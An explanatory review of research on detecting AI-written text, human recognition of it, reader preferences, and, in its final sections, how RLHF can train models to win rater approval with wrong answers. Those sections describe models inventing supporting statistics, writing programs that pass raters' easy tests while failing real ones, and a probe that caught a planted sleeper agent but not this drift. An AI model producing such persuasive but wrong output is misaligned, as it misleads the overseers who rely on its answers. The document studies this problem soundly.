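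The limit of 0.6% is also optimistic, because it treats the 495 passages as independent. If a detector tends to flag a particular author's style, it will probably flag several of that author's five passages. In the extreme case, where all five always get the same verdict, the test contains only 99 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. On the other hand, the larger test by Desai and colleagues, with no false alarms from Pangram in 9,687 texts, gives a limit of about 0.03% by the same method. With a detection rate of 90%, these limits lead to very different conclusions:

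| False-alarm rate | Flags that are right if 5% of texts are AI-written | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 99% | 97% |
| 0.6% | 89% | 60% |
| 3% | 61% | 23% |

For ordinary English prose, the best commercial detectors are probably close to the top row. All three rates are upper limits, but many of the texts in the larger test were public, and the detectors may have seen them in training. There is less reason to rely on the top row for writing unlike the test material. The writers in Epoch AI's test were established, and a detector that never flags their work could still flag a 15-year-old's.

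False alarms also add up when one person submits several texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays written before ChatGPT and found very low false-alarm rates per essay, but higher rates per applicant. For example, if errors were independent and the rate were 0.6% per essay, an applicant with four essays would have a 2.4% chance of at least one false flag. The rates rose when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use.

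### When AI edits a person's text

The arithmetic so far assumes that each text is either human or AI. But people often have a model improve their own writing, and whether flagging the result is a mistake depends on how AI text is defined. The benchmarks in the study by Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including a set in which the typical edit changed 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram has a high false-alarm rate under some definitions of AI text.

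Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a Gemini model produce new versions of published abstracts. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013–15. When the model improved the prose of these abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the results and GPTZero 38%. When the model wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero 84%. The prompt for improving the prose asked for a rewrite, so the edits went beyond light proofreading. Still, a flag from either detector could mean that the author had used AI to polish a finished abstract or to write the whole abstract.

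Editing and generation leave different traces. Shan and colleagues found that AI-generated texts scored higher than human ones on lexical diversity, which is how varied a text's vocabulary is, and entropy, which is high when a text uses its words evenly instead of repeating a few. This is compatible with the finding that models write with less variety than people, because a model can avoid repeating itself within one text and still make the same choices from one text to the next.

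When models edited human texts, lexical diversity rose only slightly and entropy fell. The largest change was a drop in the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, which had not been an important sign of AI generation. Shan and colleagues then compared their 14-feature classifier with EditLens, a trained classifier built to measure AI editing. The AUROC for each pair of text types was:

| Texts to separate | 14 style features | EditLens |
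|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

EditLens was better at detecting whether AI had touched a text at all, while the style features were better at telling AI-written text from AI-edited text. An institution that permits AI editing but not generation needs to tell the two apart, and a detector's headline accuracy doesn't measure how well it does this. The result may not hold for every AI editor, since only three models were used for editing and one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, raised entropy while the other two did not.

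Huang and colleagues trained a version of SnapJudge to sort passages into human-written, AI-polished and AI-generated. To get polished examples, they had models rewrite human passages for fluency and clarity. On test passages of prose, it gave these verdicts:

| True source | Judged human | Judged AI-polished | Judged AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AI-polished | 29% | 71% | 0.1% |
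| AI-generated | 12% | 4% | 84% |

The detector almost never labeled polished passages as AI-generated, the error that would hurt an honest author most. In proofs, it labeled 69% of polished passages as human, perhaps because polishing changes less in a proof.

Related detectors from the same project classified at most 1.1% of passages from recent preprints as AI-polished in any month, but up to 31% as AI-generated. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers now use AI for much more than polishing. Real polishing may also look different from a single rewrite with a fixed prompt. For example, they drafted most of the main text of their own paper, had Claude models polish it, and then revised it again. Their public demo now merges the "polished" and "human" categories and reports only text judged AI-generated.

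Leading general-purpose models can also judge who came up with a text's ideas, separately from who wrote the prose. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or revised the wording, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI in 81% of texts and the ideas as human in 99%, according to Desai and colleagues. A teacher or a grant committee may care more about who supplied the ideas than who wrote the prose.

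### Errors on particular groups of writers

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a March 2023 test of seven detectors, described in Liang (2026), *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*. The test used 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays on average, but only 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

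Low perplexity may explain these flags. People writing in a second language tend to use fewer and more common words, which are easier for a language model to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. After ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding vocabulary, the average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. This result is harder to interpret because a flag on an essay ChatGPT had rewritten was no longer clearly wrong.

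The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, so the 61% figure should not be applied to current detectors. One weakness of the comparison is that TOEFL candidates and American schoolchildren write about different things. A newer test by Park and colleagues avoids this by comparing each manuscript with a version edited by a native speaker. If detectors penalized non-native English, editing should have lowered the false-alarm rate. It lowered the rate from 17% to 8% for the classifier MAGE, but raised it from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT and hardly changed it for most of the other detectors. Non-native style therefore affects some detectors, but not all in the same direction.

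Park and colleagues tested no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the company that did the editing. The abstracts from 2013–15 are mildly reassuring about Pangram and GPTZero, since many of the writers were presumably not native speakers, but Karr and colleagues did not record their first languages. There is even less evidence for other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2, which is a poor proxy for the detectors schools use now.

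Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 and 2% of chemistry abstracts. Theologians may use AI more, or their prose may resemble AI writing more. The flags alone can't distinguish these explanations, and a school looking only at its own flags has the same problem.

### Measuring a whole collection

A detector that is too unreliable for verdicts on individuals can still be used to estimate how much of a large collection is AI-written. With the same symbols as before,

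flagged share = b × d + (1 − b) × f

and solving for the base rate gives

b = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

A detector can be used to estimate the share of AI-written texts in a large collection even when many of its flags are wrong. In the bottom row of the base-rate table, 5% of 10,000 texts are AI-written, and the detector catches 90% of those and falsely flags 3% of the rest. It flags 735 texts, and 39% of those flags are wrong. Adjusting the flagged share for both rates still gives the correct share of AI-written texts, (0.0735 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.05. The adjustment requires only the rough number of false flags, which is quite predictable in a large collection. Here it would average 285 and typically vary by about 17.

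Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, developed a method that doesn't need individual verdicts at all. They wanted to know how much of the peer reviewing at AI conferences was itself the work of AI. From old reviews and from reviews they generated with a model, they estimated how often each adjective appears in human and in AI sentences. This gives every sentence x a probability P(x) under human writing and Q(x) under AI writing. If a share α of the sentences comes from AI, the log-likelihood of the whole collection is

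Σ log((1 − α) × P(xᵢ) + α × Q(xᵢ))

and their estimate is the α that makes this sum largest. As with the counts of "that", the evidence builds up over many sentences. In the 2024 reviews for one conference, for example, sentences containing "commendable" were about ten times as common as before.

To test the method, they mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% AI. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, even for conferences the method had not been fitted to. The best classifier they compared it with was off by as much as 11.2 points. For real reviews written after ChatGPT's release, they estimated that AI had generated or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text, depending on the conference. They found no significant rise in AI text in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

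The weak point of all such estimates is the assumed error rates. In the worked example, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 3% would raise the estimated share from 5% to 7.1%, and collecting more texts would not correct this. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, applied a single word list to journal abstracts from 2021, when hardly anyone was using AI to write them. The estimated AI share should have been about the same everywhere, but it was at most 1% for Russia, 9% for the United States and other mainly English-speaking countries, and 17% for economics and management. This is the reverse of the 2023 bias, because native speakers' writing looked more like AI text. Fitting a separate word list to each combination of country and field removed most of the differences.

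In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used two detectors whose error rates varied by type of site. They therefore estimated error rates separately by language, type of site and text length, partly from pages saved before 2022, when almost any flag had to be false. They concluded that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

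An estimate like this can supply the base rate needed to judge a single flag. With a base rate of 24%, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% and a detection rate of 90%, about 98% of flags would be right. But the base rate has to come from a similar population. In the same month, the estimated share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones.

### Flags and mistakes

Detectors could help find errors if wrong answers looked more like AI writing than right ones did. Huang and colleagues tested this on 1,100 human proofs, each paired with an AI version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, judged whether each proof was correct. The researchers had checked that it could tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, though its verdicts can still be wrong.

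The detectors flagged most of the AI proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol had judged correct, at rates only a few percentage points below those for AI proofs it had judged incorrect. They flagged none of the human proofs it had judged incorrect. The small difference among AI proofs may arise because models use stock phrasing when they have no clear next step, but it is far too small to help decide whether a particular proof is sound.

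## Can readers recognise AI text, and do they like it less?

In May 2026, an author in contention for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of having used AI. *Granta*, the magazine that published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for trusting a chatbot. The author was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the overall prize. Desai and colleagues, who recount the case, think *Granta* was only a few months early in asking a chatbot, since the best models are now about as accurate as specialized detectors. An editor who relied on reading alone might do almost as well, or no better than chance, depending on the editor's experience and the kind of text.

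Most studies find accuracy closer to chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. In 17 of them, some of which used images or voices, the researchers were not confident that people could beat chance. The review's 24 accuracy estimates for text range from 28%, for instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two expert poets who both spotted an AI poem. Only two of the 24 are statistically above the 50% expected from guessing.

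That last count understates how well readers did. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of readers, regardless of how many texts they judged. For example, two people who screen applicants to a physical therapy program identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two readers, even a perfect score has a margin of error that reaches down to 34%, so this result could never count as better than chance. Two people tell us little about readers in general, but their scores do show that some readers can recognise AI text.

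In *Can Humans Tell?*, a study with a much larger sample, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate news fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of AI and human fragments differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, and none of the six models stood out. However, about 98% of the fragments came from AI, so only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments can have been of human texts, and the true difference could be as large as about 0.3 standard deviations. The published figures also conflict, since 1,054 people who each judged at least five fragments would have made at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318.

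*TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), is a better-balanced test, since people wrote half of its 500 texts. The 214 participants were correct in about 59% of their judgments, which is clearly better than guessing given that they made nearly 8,000. But two detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same texts, and the participants hardly improved as they went along.

By contrast, in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 annotators judged nearly 8,800 examples in nine languages and distinguished AI text from human text with an average accuracy of 87.6%.

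### Why the results differ so much

The 19 annotators were students and researchers in language technology, each judging texts in their native language. In most tasks, they also had the easier job of picking the human text from a human and an AI text shown side by side, whereas the participants in *TURING* judged texts one at a time. Readers can compare the texts in a pair without deciding how human a text has to sound.

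The share of pairs a reader gets right is the reader's AUROC, the same measure used for detectors. If readers' impressions of AI and human texts follow bell curves of equal width, a reader who gets 87.6% of pairs right would get about 79% of single texts right. Showing texts in pairs would therefore explain less than a third of the gap between 87.6% and 59%.

How well readers recognise AI text also depends on the kind of text. Wang and colleagues' annotators were 100% accurate on Russian news and at least 97% accurate on Chinese student essays, but 51% accurate on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50% on Arabic tweets. Tweets offer few clues because they are short, and models are trained on so much Wikipedia text that they imitate it well. Many of these sets had only one annotator, though, so a low score may reflect the person more than the genre. In *TURING*, structured and factual formats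 were among the easier ones to recognise, which is hard to reconcile with the Wikipedia result.

The annotators said that human texts had more specific names, numbers and places, and varied more in length, structure and mood. AI texts had more bullet points and bold type, but collecting and converting the human texts may have removed their formatting, which would explain part of this difference. The annotators then wrote new prompts telling the models to avoid these habits. On the new texts, the annotators' average accuracy fell to 72.5%. Much of their earlier success had depended on the models' default style, which a user can change with a better prompt.

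The effect of experience is clearest in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025). They hired nine freelancers, all native English speakers, to read 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. The four freelancers who didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing. The five who often used language models for writing and editing flagged 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones.

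The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones (4.0 versus 4.4 on a five-point scale). They treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they thought people make fewer grammatical mistakes than models. The experienced readers knew that models make fewer, and they looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial".

The five experienced readers then judged four more sets of articles, including some by models they had not seen before and some that a model had reworded to avoid detection. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. A single experienced reader is less dependable. One of the five caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those o1-pro wrote when instructed to sound human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of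 a human author. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the first person to do well, so the study can't establish what share of frequent users are this good.

Practice seems to help most when readers find out whether they were right. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's output only to about 55%. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports that training with explicit feedback works, correcting mistaken ideas about AI style and giving readers a more accurate sense of their own ability. People who edit AI drafts every day get similar feedback, because they know where each draft came from.

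Recognition also depends on whether readers suspect AI. In one small study in the review by Ramos, people who knew their chat partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. An overseer reading for content will usually be closer to the second group.

### Liking a text without knowing its source

Readers who can't identify AI text may still like it less or more than human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a poetry study in which readers correctly judged whether a person or an AI wrote a poem 46.6% of the time, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. Ramos found that assessors of personal statements and academic manuscripts also often rated the AI versions higher. These raters didn't know the source. When text is labeled, readers tend to favor whatever they believe a person wrote, as Haverals and Martin (2025)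 found in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*.

Ten of the annotators in the nine-language study also chose the text they liked best from sets of one human text and two AI versions, so random choice would pick an AI text two-thirds of the time. They picked the human text about half of the time, which suggests a mild overall preference for human writing. On the sets where they had trouble identifying the source, they picked an AI text at least two-thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that people lean toward AI text when they are unsure, but random choice could also produce a rate of two-thirds.

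Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) provide much better evidence in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They compared expert and general readers and ran detectors on the same texts, so their results can be used to test whether detectable writing is worse.

The researchers first recruited 28 writers from leading American programs for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each excerpt, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what to write. They had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 50 excerpts from the same instructions.

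In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate version for each author. Each training example paired a summary of a passage with the passage itself, so the model learned to turn summaries into that author's prose. The researchers excluded the test passages from the training data. Each version then wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for that author.

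The judges were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from an online research platform. They saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style.

### What the odds ratios mean

The study gives its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here, the odds ratio is the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt divided by the odds that the reader picks the human one. A value above 1 means that readers favor the AI text. Since a reader has to pick one or the other, the odds for the human excerpt are the inverse of the odds for the AI excerpt. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI text, then

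odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Suppose readers pick the AI text 70% of the time. The odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for the AI text and 0.43 for the human one, and 2.33/0.43 is about 5.4. So an odds ratio of 5.4 means seven choices out of ten, a smaller majority than the number might suggest. The study's own predicted shares for fine-tuned text match this formula, and the same conversion gives the shares for prompted text:

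| Share of choices for the AI text (odds ratio) | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompting alone | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Quality, after fine-tuning | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Style, prompting alone | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Style, after fine-tuning | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

When the AI was only prompted, the experts clearly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers thought the AI excerpts were slightly better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI excerpts. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones.

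After changing their minds about quality, the experts may have only slightly preferred the AI text. The 95% confidence interval for their odds ratio of 1.87 corresponds to choosing it between 52% and 63% of the time. Their preference for the fine-tuned model's style is much firmer. The quality result doesn't depend on a few authors, because the AI text received more than half of the quality choices for 28 of the 30.

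Fine-tuning sometimes produced ungrammatical or inconsistent text, so the researchers had GPT-4o correct errors and smooth out awkward passages in the fine-tuned excerpts before anyone judged them. They describe no such step for the human writers. Proofreading could explain part of a 58% share, but seems unlikely to explain a 74% share on style.

General readers preferred the AI's writing on average, but they rarely agreed on particular texts. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of prompted text, it was 0.08 for general readers and 0.41 for experts. The experts were evidently responding to some of the same things in the excerpts. For example, two of them independently objected to the same metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. An institution that collects approval from general readers would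 therefore learn little about which of two excerpts is better.

Other evidence suggests that general readers also prefer AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared AI and human passages without knowing the source, and 54% preferred the AI's. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report a related analysis in which 131 lay judges consistently preferred AI writing. They also interviewed the expert writers, some of whom lost confidence in their own taste after learning they had chosen AI text.

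### Is detectable writing worse writing?

An overseer who took a detector's flag as a sign of poor quality would have been largely right about how experts judged the prompted excerpts in this experiment, but wrong about general readers. Pangram flagged nearly all of these excerpts, and they lost about 73% of the experts' quality comparisons, but general readers slightly preferred them. Pangram flagged almost none of the AI excerpts produced after fine-tuning, and the ones it missed beat human excerpts that it had also left unflagged.

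The researchers also found that when experts judged the quality of prompted text, the odds of their choosing an excerpt fell by a factor of about 7.5 as Pangram's score rose from 0 to 1 (the odds ratio of 0.13 in the table). This nearly repeats the comparison between human and AI excerpts, because Pangram scored almost every human excerpt near 0 and almost every prompted AI excerpt near 1. It therefore adds little separate evidence that more detectable writing is worse.

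The test therefore can't show whether the more detectable of two AI excerpts is usually the worse one, which an overseer would need to know to use detector scores to choose between a model's outputs. After fine-tuning, the link disappeared or became slightly positive, but almost every score was low, so there was little variation left to study.

The researchers also examined why experts disliked the prompted text. To count clichés, they had Claude Opus 4.1 list candidates in each excerpt. Two of the researchers then checked the lists separately, and only phrases that both considered clichés were kept. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices clichés accounted for.

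For prompted text, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link, and clichés together with two other style features accounted for 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés was 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Chakrabarty and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that preferences reversed because fine-tuning removes such quirks. Clichés explain about a sixth of the experts' aversion to the prompted text, and roughly three-quarters of it remains unexplained even with all three features. The estimate also assumes that nothing else makes an excerpt both full of clichés and unpopular, as a badly imagined scene might. The fall to 1.3% is hard to interpret because the experts had no aversion left to explain after fine-tuning.

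After fine-tuning, Pangram caught one of 30 excerpts and GPTZero caught none, but neither detector is likely to have had examples from these 30 custom models. A classifier trained on their output might have found a difference, just as one trained on mathematical proofs caught many that Pangram missed.

The models in this experiment date from 2024. Pangram still easily detected text from newer models when Epoch AI had them imitate fiction writers, but it is unclear whether experts would still dislike that writing. Literary fiction is also a special case, because style is a large part of what makes it good. A cliché in a medical answer might irritate an expert without making the answer less correct.

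### What sounding human can cost

In the literary experiment, fine-tuning made the AI text harder to detect and better liked. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found that hiding the signs of AI can have a drawback. They had nine freely downloadable models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users.

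The researchers measured how detectable the AI replies were by training a version of BERT to separate them from human ones. They also measured how close each AI reply was in meaning to the reply that the user had really written. A program turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the two lists. A score of 1 means essentially the same meaning, and a score near 0 means that the replies have little in common.

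When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding ten of the user's old replies and some related posts to the prompt made the AI replies harder to detect. The best setup for each model typically lowered the classifier's accuracy by about ten points, which still left it far above chance. Fine-tuning had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect, so it is not a reliable way to avoid detection, at least by a classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's output.

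As the replies became less detectable, they moved further from what the users had said. The median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. The researchers then had each model write 20 replies to every post. On Reddit, picking the reply closest in meaning to the real one gave a median similarity of 0.36, while picking the one that looked most human gave 0.19.

The second test doesn't quite support the fundamental trade-off that Pagan and colleagues describe. The same reply won both contests 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. If sounding human and matching the user's meaning worked against each other, the overlap should have been below 5%. Picking the most human-looking reply also left the similarity about the same as not picking at all. Within a set of candidates, the two qualities seem mostly unrelated. The loss of meaning came earlier,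 from the changes to the prompts and the models.

The loss is also less serious than a loss of accuracy would be, because two people can give very different replies to the same post and both can make sense. Some of the traits that made the AI replies detectable were hardly defects. Toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms, presumably because the models were more polite than the users.

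### Posts that readers recognize and trust

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, studied a more everyday use of AI, in which a person drafts a post and a model refines it. They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's small Gemma 3 4B, rewrite each one with four prompts. Each of 214 participants saw one original and three rewritten posts, without labels. Participants first rated, on a five-point scale, how trustworthy each post was and how transparent it was about what its information rested on. They then judged whether a person had written each post without AI.

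On average, the rewriting made no difference to the ratings. The estimated effect on trust was 0.02 points (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.13). Participants correctly identified 49% of the posts, or 56.5% excluding "don't know" answers. Joos and colleagues conclude that readers can't reliably detect the changes.

Those totals understate participants' ability to recognise AI text, because three-quarters of the posts were rewritten and participants tended to assume the author was human. When they gave a definite answer, they labeled 50% of the rewritten posts as AI, but 25% of the originals. If both kinds of post counted equally, their accuracy would be about 63%, slightly above the result in *TURING*.

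The choice of prompt affected the ratings. The simplest prompt contained only an instruction to refine the post, while the most detailed one added instructions to fit it to LinkedIn and include an idea that was not in the original. Compared with the simplest prompt, the most detailed one raised trust by 0.23 points and transparency by 0.24. It also raised the share of posts that participants recognized as AI from 39% to 49%, but with only about 160 judgments per prompt, that increase could be due to chance.

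The comparison between the two models is more solid. Participants recognized 49% of Claude's posts and 37% of Gemma's, yet they rated Claude's 0.18 points higher for trust. This is another case where recognizable signs of AI did not go with lower ratings, although nobody ran a detector on the posts. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI did rate the rewritten ones lower. Most participants may have had little reason to hold AI use against a post, since the researchers hadn't mentioned AI before the ratings.

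One prompt asked the models to fit the post to LinkedIn without sounding like AI. Participants recognized 45% of the resulting posts as AI-written, compared with 41% when the prompt left out the instruction not to sound like AI. The difference is too small to show that the instruction backfired, but there is no sign that it helped.

The most detailed prompt had the model add an idea of its own, which the original post's writer had never checked. Participants could not see this, and they rated these posts as more trustworthy than posts that a model had only refined.

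## Why do wrong or flattering answers win approval?

Readers trusted LinkedIn posts more when a model had added an idea of its own, even though they had no way to check that idea. Raters whose judgments are used in training often can't check a model's answers either, and the consequences are larger because developers adjust the model toward whatever the raters approve.

Wen and colleagues explain that RLHF saves money by using raters with limited time in place of experts, and a reward model in place of the raters. Hurried raters tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or agreeable, and a reward model trained on their choices will tend to score such answers highly.

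Training can then magnify these tendencies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution is

probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before × e^(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high rewards. In the most common kind of reward model, the gap in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other.

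Suppose that a model puts an invented statistic in 20% of its answers. Raters can't check it, and they prefer the answer with the statistic in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the answers are otherwise alike, training multiplies the odds of an invented statistic by 1.5 to the power β:

| Strength of training (β) | Answers with an invented statistic |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
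| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a near-universal habit in the model. The same process can also help the overseer. If raters preferred the answer without the statistic in 60% of comparisons, a β of 5 would cut the habit from 20% to 3%. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula shows why even a small bias in ratings deserves attention.

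### Approval rose and correctness did not

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real raters. They used two small, now long outdated models, Llama-2-7B to answer questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had the model pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark.

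For the questions, they trained with two reward models. The "task-specific" one imitated people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. The "general" one came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. The researchers saw that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude reward matched the raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the raters matched each other (0.63).

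Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the answers to 250 questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and both were paid more for correct verdicts.

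| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong-approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-way choice, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

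Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since nine of the ten programming raters and more than 70% of the question raters made more errors after RLHF.

In a control, the researchers rewarded the model only for being correct. Correctness went up, and the wrong-approval rate rose much less than under the imitation rewards. This is good evidence that the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

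### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The raters' written explanations give some idea of what had changed. The question-answering model invented evidence before and after RLHF, but before RLHF that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On one question about shifting funds toward open-access journals, the RLHF-trained model supported the wrong option with figures on economic gains in Britain and Australia. The rater agreed, citing the statistics.

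The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before RLHF, an argument might begin by supporting one option and end by supporting the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, the arguments supported one option throughout, quoted parts of the passage that seemed to back it, and contained mistakes about cause and effect that were harder to spot.

Raters usually wrote a few simple tests, and training changed the programs in ways that helped them pass those tests. One rater approved a wrong program from the trained model that passed all of the rater's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and were less likely to contain the common mistakes that raters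 looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wrong or flattering answers can win approval without the model intending to mislead anyone. Training favored whatever passed the check, and a program that passes two easy tests often also passes a rater's easy tests.

This may be why a promising lie-detection method failed. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Earlier researchers tried one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and it separated flawed from sound programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the model they trained with RLHF, it did no better than chance, even after tuning.

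The sleeper agent's flaws always came with a trigger, which may leave a clear trace in the activations. A model that has drifted toward writing wrong but persuasive programs may have no internal sign that a given program is wrong. Overseers should therefore be cautious about any method that has worked only on deception that researchers planted.

### A serious problem with the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work and found problems in its code. The training program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. They had GPT-4o check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and it was rated insufficient in about 86–88% of the examples. The reward model was given none of the story, only the question, the two options and the language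 model's argument.

In that situation, the model usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, so training could teach the model little besides persuasion. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the setup for the general reward by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy barely exceeded chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain.

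Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates real supervision, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long source. They still regard the result as an example of unintended deception. One reader objected that the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice and never mentioned these restrictions.

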